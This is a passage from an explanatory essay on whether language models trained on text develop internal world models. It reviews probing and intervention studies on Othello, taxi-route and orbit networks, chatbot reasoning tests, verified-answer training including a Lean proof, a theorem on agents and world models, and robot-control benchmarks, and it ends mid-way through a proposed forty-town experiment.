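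Othello-GPT therefore clearly has a world model in the minimal sense. It also largely meets the further condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a *learned* world model, that no equally simple function can compute the model from the input. A linear function of the moves can determine which squares are occupied, but not which colour the discs are.

### Many small rules instead of one algorithm

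It is less clear that Othello-GPT has a "world model" in the strong sense. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board first and the legal moves afterwards, but from about the middle of the game onwards, it often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a shortcut may predict legal moves nearly as well as using the full board. Flipping a disc still changed the predictions correctly at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

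Researchers who analyzed the network's internals in 2024 concluded that it computes even the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. For example, a rule might mark D5 as captured if someone has just played C5, D5 held an enemy disc and E5 held a friendly one. This was their best guess, and they could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

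A person would follow the game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type can't repeat a step indefinitely, so it would need about 60 layers to follow a full game that way, and Othello-GPT has eight. Applying many local rules at once may be close to the best it can do, and the result is still a board that the network uses.

Two re-examinations in 2025 produced conflicting evidence. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models. This makes it unlikely that the board representation is a quirk of one network or one probe, but it provides little evidence about how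 the models use that representation.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what an Othello network relies on when it learns a new task. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. The games used the same opening moves in different orders, and some reached the same board by different routes. A network that generalises from the board should give those games the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network like Othello-GPT scored 0.70, no better than an identical network with no Othello training (0.71). It scored 0.62 at giving different boards different labels, while the untrained network scored 0.84.

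The trained networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, some of the boards were wrong but had exactly the right legal moves. Training on move prediction rewards a network only for identifying the legal next moves.

But other results in the same paper favour the network trained on Othello. It was 95.6% accurate at telling whether Black or White had more discs, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. So the trained network can use its encoding of the board for new tasks that depend on the board, but it doesn't do so by default when it has only 100 arbitrary labels to learn from.

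### A robot whose instructions change meaning

A computer program also changes a situation step by step without describing it. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT trained a network on programs in Karel, a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. According to Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, the training data paired each program with the situations before and after it runs. At first the network produced random instructions. Halfway through training, its programs were grammatical but did the wrong thing, and after about three quarters, more than 90% of them were correct. A probe could read from the network's activations which way the robot was facing.

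The probe might, however, have been interpreting the instructions itself. If the activations merely record the instructions so far, a probe can still learn that a robot facing north faces west after "turn left". Jin tested this by changing the meanings of the instructions. If "turn left" now means "turn right", for example, the same program leaves the robot facing east. The new language is just as regular as the old one, so a probe that interprets instructions itself should learn it just as easily. The probe should have trouble if the activations already encode that the robot faces west. It did not adapt to the changed meanings, which suggests that the network was tracking the robot.

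This neatly solves a problem that affects every probe, and it would be worth copying elsewhere. But it shows only where the information comes from. Testing whether the network uses the robot's direction to write the next instruction would require changing that direction in the activations, as researchers did with the Othello model.

### Taxi rides through an impossible Manhattan

The best-known evidence of incoherence comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each text gives a starting point and a destination, then lists compass directions without naming the intersections in between. The real street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes under varying traffic, and one on random walks.

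Nearly every turn that these networks predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. But Vafa and colleagues show that a legal next move can be very weak evidence of a world model. If Connect Four were played on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid was full, a program that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns would so rarely be full.

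They therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The *compression* test samples 30 continuations that the network rates as likely after one route and checks whether it also gives each of their steps a probability above 1% after the other. The *distinction* test checks whether the network allows different continuations after routes that lead to different situations, as it should.

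The random-walk network passed the distinction test almost perfectly but scored only 0.50 on compression. The other two did badly on both tests, with compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05. The compression test is strict, because a pair fails if any one of its 30 continuations fails. If a network wrongly rejected one continuation in 50, independently each time, it would fail about 45% of pairs.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when they could not otherwise explain a route. The resulting map was a tangle, with streets labelled northwest that ran east and flyovers that would have to cross other streets. When the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes did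 not explain the tangle.

Detours caused some networks to produce far fewer valid routes. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network was much more robust. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns with random legal ones, and 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters.

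The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games did much better on the same tests than its bag of rules might suggest. It scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction, and it hardly ever failed after detours. The copy trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression and nearly always failed when the researchers replaced one move in ten. Many local rules can therefore add up to consistent behaviour if the training games are varied enough. The tournament copy also had far fewer training games, which may explain part of the difference.

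### The map was there, but the taxi got lost

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas defended the random-walk taxi network by examining its activations instead of reconstructing a map from its routes. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activations to change the encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network output the turn that leads from there to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases with edits for random intersections.

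The network also encodes most of the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and then a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew most in 77% of cases. A separate signal gives the direction of the destination. With that signal removed, the taxi still made legal turns but could no longer find distant destinations.

They explain the impossible streets by proposing that the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of the activations. If the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can exceed it, and the network then predicts a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. This happens mainly on rides unlike those in training. Training rides began 9 moves from their destination, while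 those used to draw the map began a median of 32 moves away.

The overlap does less harm than it could, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, and confusing two of them often causes no error. Vafa and colleagues had criticised the Othello networks for grouping situations by their legal next moves. The taxi network does this too, but it also has a map that distinguishes nearly every intersection.

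Beckmann and colleagues also question the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network placed both taxis at the correct shared intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the network still almost always placed both taxis correctly. The test therefore seems to measure how hard the rest of the ride is.

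When they kept strengthening the signal for the true position during the ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but almost a third of the pairs still failed, and the defence covers only the random-walk network. The table combines the original compression scores with measurements by Beckmann and colleagues.

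| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where editing the position works more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 94.0% |

The network that was best at finding shortest routes had hardly any map by these measures. The amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because the network for varying traffic was trained on about ten times as many rides and its map was about as poor. Random walks turn down streets that no efficient route would use, so predicting them requires more of the map.

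The random-walk network has a world model in the minimal sense and comes close to one part of the strong sense, because its map is nearly complete and it can follow a move from one intersection to the next. It still gives wrong directions. To give true answers reliably, the network needs a good internal map and must also find the right place on it every time.

### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which predicts where a planet will be but not why. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two bodies and the distance r between them:

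F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then trained the network further to output forces. If it had been working with something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers also trained it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), does not depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when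 it was applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network couldn't infer the mass from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two of the true forces from each test system in the training data. Since the masses stay constant within a system, the network only had to work out the distance. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was nonsensical again.

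Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to two design choices. The first network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins instead of as a number. Every bin was a separate token that started with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions had nothing in common at first. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances, let alone a force. When Liu and colleagues fed in coordinates directly and added some noise during training, their networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

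The other choice is how much of the past the network can see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M the sun's mass. A network that sees 100 positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues found both. With 100 positions, probes read the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the force rose to 0.999 and the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

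This reply shows that the architecture can learn a force, but it tested a narrower case than the original experiment. Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every system, whereas in the original experiment the mass varied and could not be worked out from two positions. They also relied on probes alone, so we don't know whether the networks used the force they encoded.

The network with the longer context made better predictions. Ellipses are less sensitive to noise than forces, so training for accurate prediction favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. An ellipse is a good model of an orbit, and a network that relies on one has a world model in the minimal sense. But it can't predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, which is an example *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* uses to explain what a simulator is for. A world model in the strong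 sense must be able to make predictions like that, and training for accurate prediction did not produce that ability here.

### Chess, pulleys and conversations

Each of these networks learned a single task. Chatbots learn from text on all kinds of subjects, and the evidence about them is weaker because researchers have mostly tested their answers rather than their internal states.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model only on chess games, and Li and colleagues report that it predicted legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to follow the board. In *LLMs aren’t world models*, Kreinin describes playing deliberately weak moves against general chatbots to lead them away from the openings common in chess books. At about move 10, one model tried to move a knight that wasn't there. In August 2025, a newer model lost track of the board by move 9.

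Kreinin's claim that knowing the position hardly helps in predicting chess text is wrong for a network trained only on moves. It could be right for a chatbot, because chess is a tiny part of its training text and a better model of the board would hardly reduce its overall error. The failures would then show what the training rewards rather than what such networks can learn. They come from a few games played against unnamed models more than a year ago, so they don't give a failure rate or show how the models of late 2026 play.

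Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the arrangement. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, so any further clue should be acceptable after both or neither. GPT-4 was consistent in only 21% of the situations tested. It could therefore solve the puzzles without keeping a stable record of which arrangements were still possible.

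Their later paper tried a small version of the orbit test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. These models could presumably have recited Newton's law if asked, so they failed to get from the numbers to the law. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and it was hard because the models weren't told that the outcome was a force.

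Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, borrowed a test from research on human reasoning. They gave models pulley systems drawn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in text. The models had to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it multiplies the force of a pull. Their exact answers were only slightly better than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the right answers. The estimates depended on the number of ropes and pulleys, but not on the height of the ceiling or the width of the rope, which are irrelevant to mechanical advantage.

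Counting ropes and pulleys could produce that result without any model of how they work together, so Robertson and Wolff also showed the models a working system next to a fake one with disconnected parts. The models picked the working system as having the greater mechanical advantage 84% of the time, but their explanations treated both systems as connected. They may have encoded the connections and failed to put them into words, or they may have relied on some feature of the drawing that correlated with working systems. Distinguishing these possibilities would require examining the activations.

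Conversations come closest to ordinary use. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to short dialogues about, for example, who left which fruit in which room. In one dialogue, the reply to a question about whether Noah left oranges in the garage changes from "he didn't" to "he did". A model passes only if it answers a yes-or-no question correctly for the original dialogue and every altered version.

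Ten models passed between 14% and 49% of the full sets on the dialogues that the researchers altered by hand. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two best, answered 74% of the original questions correctly but passed only 49% of the sets. Some models hardly followed the dialogue. The smallest Llama was right on 96% of the questions whose answer was no but only 11% of those whose answer was yes, so it was mostly answering no.

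These are small or old models, and GPT-3.5 is the only commercial chatbot among them. A few of the marked errors are also debatable. If a speaker says that "some" grapefruits are in the playroom, the test counts "not all" as part of the meaning, which people usually intend but the word doesn't strictly imply. Still, the method is good because changing one word should cause errors in a model that relies on typical associations between fruit and rooms, but not in one that keeps an accurate record of the situation.

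Encoding the situation may not be enough either. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lepori and colleagues, who found that language models can form a representation from the prompt and then fail to use it when the task requires it, much like the taxi that has a map but loses its place. The philosopher Ben Levinstein told Communications of the ACM that language models have "abstracted hypotheses" about parts of the world, which work alongside shallower rules of thumb. This fairly describes the evidence for general models, which supports partial world models in the minimal sense. None of these tests supports a world model in the strong sense.

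### From move lists to ordinary text

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict symbols can develop an internal state that mirrors something the symbols never describe, and can rely on that state to predict well. The network needed only the record of moves, which is consistent with the language-sufficiency position, and it succeeded by building a model of the board, which is consistent with the world-model position. The result fits best with the view that a good enough predictor of text may have to contain a world model.

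Ordinary text may not have the same effect, because a record of Othello moves has properties that most text lacks. The moves determine the board completely, whereas a news report leaves out most of the situation it describes. The rules never change, and every recorded move is legal, so the training data contain no equivalent of a lie or a mistake. Each move also depends on the board. In a story about a dinner party, very few words depend on where each guest is sitting, so a network that tracked the seating would barely improve its predictions.

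Training on random games and random walks produced good internal models, while training on tournament games and efficient routes produced poor ones. This is also worrying because ordinary text, which people write for a purpose, resembles the tournament games more than the random ones. It leaves out the moves that nobody would make, and those moves often reveal how a situation works.

Ordinary text often states what game records leave implicit. A chess book prints diagrams of the position, and a novel sometimes mentions who is in the room. A network that processes such passages gets direct information for correcting its representation of the situation, which Othello-GPT never had.

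## What training beyond text adds: checked answers, actions and built-in simulators

Developers of the leading models of 2026 first train them to predict text. They then train them on images, on answers that people or programs check, and on the results of the models' own actions, such as running code they wrote. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* suggests that training through interaction can strengthen whatever a network has already learned about the world from text. The leading models are therefore a poor test of the language-sufficiency position, because when one of them gives a true answer, the later training may have supplied something the text lacked.

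### How checking corrects a network

In *reinforcement learning* with checked answers, a network writes several solutions to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. Text prediction instead trains the network to predict whatever the writer put next, even if it was a mistake.

Krestnikov's mathematics problems illustrate the difference. Training on equal numbers of correct solutions and solutions that follow the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives a network little basis for favoring either. Suppose it answers 3 × (2 + 5) with 21 half of the time and with 11 the other half. A program that does the arithmetic accepts only 21. If the network then trains only on accepted solutions, the false rule disappears from its training data, even though the original text contained no evidence against it. But both rules give 7 for 1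 × (2 + 5), so checking only problems like that one would leave the false rule in place.

Checking also changes the limit on what a network can learn about the world. If F stands for the checkers' verdicts, and the model M depends on the world W only through the text T and those verdicts, then

I(M;W) ≤ I(T,F;W).

The right-hand side can be larger than I(T;W), the limit for text alone. Suppose no text gives a town's latitude, but a checker can look at a satellite map. Each yes-or-no answer to a guess such as "north of 45 degrees" provides at most one bit and can halve the remaining range. Ten answers can narrow a range of 90 degrees to less than a tenth of a degree.

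Human checkers add their own mistakes to F, and training then rewards answers that people would accept. Christiano and colleagues describe this problem. A program that runs code or multiplies numbers can have bugs, but its errors don't come from popular misconceptions.

### A proof that no earlier text contained

Mathematics suits this kind of training especially well because programs can check whole proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean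 code people have ever written.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly this statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

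Claude can't have copied the proof, because nobody had written one, but some of the ideas were old. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov, which settled a related problem about function fields. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to it. Alpöge found a simpler setting that combined two useful ideas and guided the work towards its analogue in the real problem. Claude then supplied much of what was missing. For example, it proposed how many times to repeat a construction called a theta lift so that the repetitions would imitate multiplicity.

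More of this was new than in Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, because no proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been published. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude produced a complete Lean proof in about eleven days. Mathematicians had published a proof in the 1990s, so Claude's task was to make every step explicit enough for a computer to check.

The Riemann proof rules out the crudest version of the language-sufficiency position, in which a network only repeats or lightly rearranges what people have written. It is compatible with a better version, in which a network can also work out what existing text implies. The axioms and definitions in existing text already implied the proof, just as the medical papers Swanson read implied a link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. But Claude's training included much more than predicting text, so the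 proof doesn't show that predicting text would have been enough to find it.

Supporters of the world-model position could plausibly argue that finding a counterpart to multiplicity requires an internal model of the mathematical structures involved, but we can't tell from the proof whether it does. Lean checks a proof by applying rules to symbols, without any model of the primes, and a network might find a proof because it has learned very well which symbolic steps tend to work. With Othello-GPT, researchers had to change the network's activations to find out whether it relied on a representation of the board.

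### Why mathematics may be a special case

Axioms and definitions are enough to prove a theorem, but most facts about the world can't be derived this way. For example, reasoning from the meaning of "city" won't reveal Rome's latitude, so a system that gives it correctly must have got the information from somewhere else.

Reference is also much less of a problem in mathematics. A proof checker can confirm that the code proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had to judge that when they vetted it, but they could do so by comparing definitions. No definition in Mathlib could connect "Rome" to a city in Italy.

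Truth-tracking needs a different test here too, because Nozick's condition concerns what someone would believe if a statement were false, and a theorem could not have been false. A more useful test is whether the system would also have presented a false statement as proved. A system can pass this test mainly because of its proof checker. Suppose only one in a thousand of a model's attempted proofs is correct. If the proof checker Lean rejects the other 999, everything the system publishes is true.

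A model can also doubt a result that is correct. Anthropic reports that Claude was at first sceptical about an earlier result it had found while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the result, and a Lean version passed the standard validation. So we can't infer from a proved result how reliable the model's unchecked judgements are.

Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes a lot of programming and engineering, but leaves out many questions people want true answers to, such as what a long-dead politician intended or whether a school reform will still be helping in twenty years. For these, a model has to rely on text, human ratings and whatever habits of reasoning carry over from problems with checkable answers. The mathematical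 results don't show how much carries over.

### Predicting what happens after an action

Checking can also teach a network about the consequences of actions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Word to World*, using five text-only environments. Someone types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the environment returns a description of what happens. The researchers gave language models the exchange so far and the latest action, and asked them to predict the description.

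They then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tens of thousands of recorded exchanges per environment. The table shows how often predictions matched the real reply exactly, first for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without this training and then for the trained Qwen model.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen after training | Consistency over whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
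| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 18% | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59% | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The low scores without examples partly reflect unfamiliar wording, because an exact match requires the right phrasing as well as the right event. Three examples can't have taught Claude much about how kitchens or laboratories work. GPT-5's score on SciWorld rose from 13% to 49% with three examples. But a much smaller model trained on recorded consequences beat every model without that training in every environment.

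For the last column, Li and colleagues had agents based on seven other language models work through tasks in an environment simulated by the trained Qwen model. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment and divided the success rate by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. A score of 1 means that the replayed actions succeeded as often as the agents did when working there directly.

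Small errors could ruin a long task. If a model predicts each reply with 79% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets ten replies in a row right only about 10% of the time. The WebShop score of 0.67 is much better than this suggests, presumably because many errors concern details that don't affect the purchase. But the simulation still drifted, mainly because the model could not predict which products a search would return. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, consistency for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

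The simulated world was also less reliable for agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o, which produced the recorded exchanges used for training. The weaker GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the simulation, but only 69% when its actions were replayed in the real environment, where it normally completed 97%. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, training on exchanges from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency from 0.49 to 0.81. This resembles the taxi-route result, in which random walks produced a much better map than efficient journeys.

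These results favour the language-sufficiency position in one respect, because the trained models only predict text. But the text is unusual because it records what followed each action, including failed ones, and comes from programs with fixed rules rather than from writers who leave out the obvious. For ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model also received a full description of the starting situation, including things the agent couldn't see. Predicting text seems to be enough for a usable simulator of a rule-governed environment if the text records the environment's behaviour this thoroughly, which ordinary text rarely does.

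### What competence at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it.

Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe them, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent has at least two actions and, given a goal, chooses among them without randomness. A goal can have up to n steps, such as visiting one room and then another, and can include alternative ways to succeed. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

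The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes sticks, and an observer wants to know the probability P that a push opens it. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals. Both involve pushing the door 100 times and returning to the same spot after each push. One goal requires the door to open at most r times, and the other requires more than r. The two goals begin with different moves, so the robot's first move shows which it chose.

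A perfect agent chooses whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If P is 0.7, it chooses "more than r" as long as r is below 70, and "at most r" from 70 onwards. The observer can infer that P is about 0.7 by asking about every value of r, without seeing the robot push the door. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, since the two goals are about equally likely to succeed when r is near 70. But it can't switch at 95, because the door would almost never open that often and the agent would fail far more often than the theorem allows.

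Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. If the second agent keeps up that success rate on goals with 10,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.009. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it maintains its success rate on long goals.

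The agent needs no such model for goals it must achieve with its next action. To open the door in one move, the robot needs to know that pushing works more often than pulling, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at such goals.

The theorem does not apply to a network that only predicts text, because such a network has no goals to achieve. It still wouldn't apply if we treated each token as an action and the text so far as the state, because the theorem requires that the network can return to earlier states, and text only gets longer. Even if it did apply, the recovered "environment" would contain only the rule that adding a token makes the text one token longer.

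A chatbot that follows instructions in a game or on a computer is closer to the theorem's agent. But the original proof assumes that the agent can observe everything that matters, and a chatbot usually can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. Applying the theorem to a chatbot would still require showing that it is competent at long and varied goals. The taxi network trained on shortest routes, for example, was excellent at its usual task but failed after a few detours, so its poor map doesn't contradict the theorem.

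The theorem also guarantees less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information needed to build a model, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses that model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without planning. The result supports the world-model position's claim that a competent agent needs information about how its environment works. But it gives no reason to think designers must supply that information as a separate component, since any training that produces enough competence will suffice.

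### A simulator built in from the start

Yann LeCun does want a separate world model. His 2022 proposal, as summarised in *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), includes one that fills in missing information about the present situation and predicts the results of imagined sequences of actions, so that the system can compare plans before it acts.

LeCun's design predicts abstract states instead of words or pixels. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to work out where every leaf on a windblown tree will be, although a driver only needs to know that the tree will still be beside the road. LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, first turns each observation into a summary. In simplified form, training minimises

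‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²,

where x is what the system observes now, a is an action, y is what it observes afterwards, f produces the summary and g predicts the next one. The summary can leave out the leaves. It could also leave out everything, because giving every observation the same summary would reduce the error to zero, so the training needs some way to prevent that.

Zidan and colleagues add several reasons to doubt that language models can do the same job. Text consists of separate symbols, whereas the physical world is continuous and has far more dimensions. They also argue that language models generally lack a lasting record of the state of the world and have trouble with causal reasoning and long-range planning.

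Dubois replies that LeCun confuses a model's interface with its internal representation. Othello-GPT, for example, outputs only moves but encodes a board internally. Dubois then describes a series of steps from language models to JEPA. The first is to predict several tokens at once. This improved results on a coding test by 15%, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 uses it. The next steps are to predict a summary of the text still to come, and then the network's own next internal state. Only the last step, to JEPA itself, requires records of actions and their results.

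The formal part of this reply is weak. Dubois fits language models into the definition of a world model by treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Every language model then counts as a world model, whether or not it represents anything besides text. The series of steps is more useful because it shows that a network can learn to predict abstract states while still training on text.

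Predicting summaries or internal states may help a network extract more from its text, but the text still limits what it can learn about the world. The architecture can change gradually, but the network gets new information only at the last step, when it observes what happens after an action. Dubois identifies this step as the point where data become scarce, with roughly a billion samples compared with ten trillion tokens of text.

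### Language models in control of a robot

A built-in world model should help most with controlling a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests general language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

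In a broader ranking of robot-control systems, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) places language models first and second, ahead of every architecture designed specifically for robot control. On five tests that the company has followed since January 2025, the best system now succeeds at least four times out of five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. The robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image and produced a good likeness after five iterations.

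These results make it hard to argue that useful physical control requires a component built to predict abstract states. Such a component could still help, because language models have had far more training than most robot-control systems, and a built-in simulator trained on the same scale might do better. The results also don't show that language alone is enough, because Astra can work from images and its developers trained it on much more than text. During the humanoid test, it could also try an action, see it fail and write down what to change.

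The rule about notes and code is the part of the test most relevant to the language-sufficiency position. A model can keep what it learns about the robot during practice only by writing it down, so its score in the new scenes depends partly on how much practical knowledge about a body can be expressed in words and code. But every model practises before it is scored, so the score alone can't show how much came from the notes and how much from what the model had learned before its first attempt.

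## Experiments that would tell the two positions apart

A language model that controls a robot well may rely on rich relations among words or on an internal model of the robot, and its score doesn't show which. Accuracy on any subject has this problem, because very different mechanisms can make the same correct predictions. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayan calendars and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient geared device, predicted eclipses precisely from repeating cycles, without any account of gravity. Eclipse predictions alone could not have shown whether those cycles or Newton's theory captured the cause. Predicting the path of a new comet could have shown this, because Newton's theory needed only a few observations to do it, and no calendar had a cycle for the comet.

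Decoding doesn't decide the matter either, because probes can also find latitude in static embeddings.

### What a decisive test needs

An experiment can tell the two positions apart only if it includes cases where the facts and the associations disagree. The words around "Rome" are typical of Italy, and Rome is in Italy, so a right answer about Rome is weak evidence of how the network reached it. Barenholtz recommends testing items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbours suggest.

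Researchers also need a baseline computed only from associations in the same text. Without one, anyone can attribute any answer to associations afterwards. Researchers should also fix their predictions before running the test. Otherwise, supporters of the language-sufficiency position can explain a network's correct answer to a conflict case by saying its associations were richer than expected, and supporters of the world-model position can blame a wrong answer on gaps in its world model. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers locked their test plans in a public repository and took their main pass rates from the locked versions.

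A network that models its text well but gets the conflict cases wrong counts against the language-sufficiency position. The world-model position predicts that a network without a world model will fail, so only a network that succeeds without one counts against that position. A decisive test therefore has to measure both whether the answers are right and what they depend on.

### A proposed test with forty towns

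The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. An imaginary country has 40 towns on a flat plain, with random syllables for names. The towns form 780 pairs. Researchers write letters, travel stories and price lists that give the straight-line distance for 400 of these pairs, each in a different document. They train a text-only network on the documents and ask it for the other 380 distances. The network has to answer directly, because a program it wrote could work out the map instead.

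The stated distances are more than enough to determine the map. Forty towns have 80 coordinates, but sliding or rotating the whole map doesn't change the distances, which leaves 77 unknowns.

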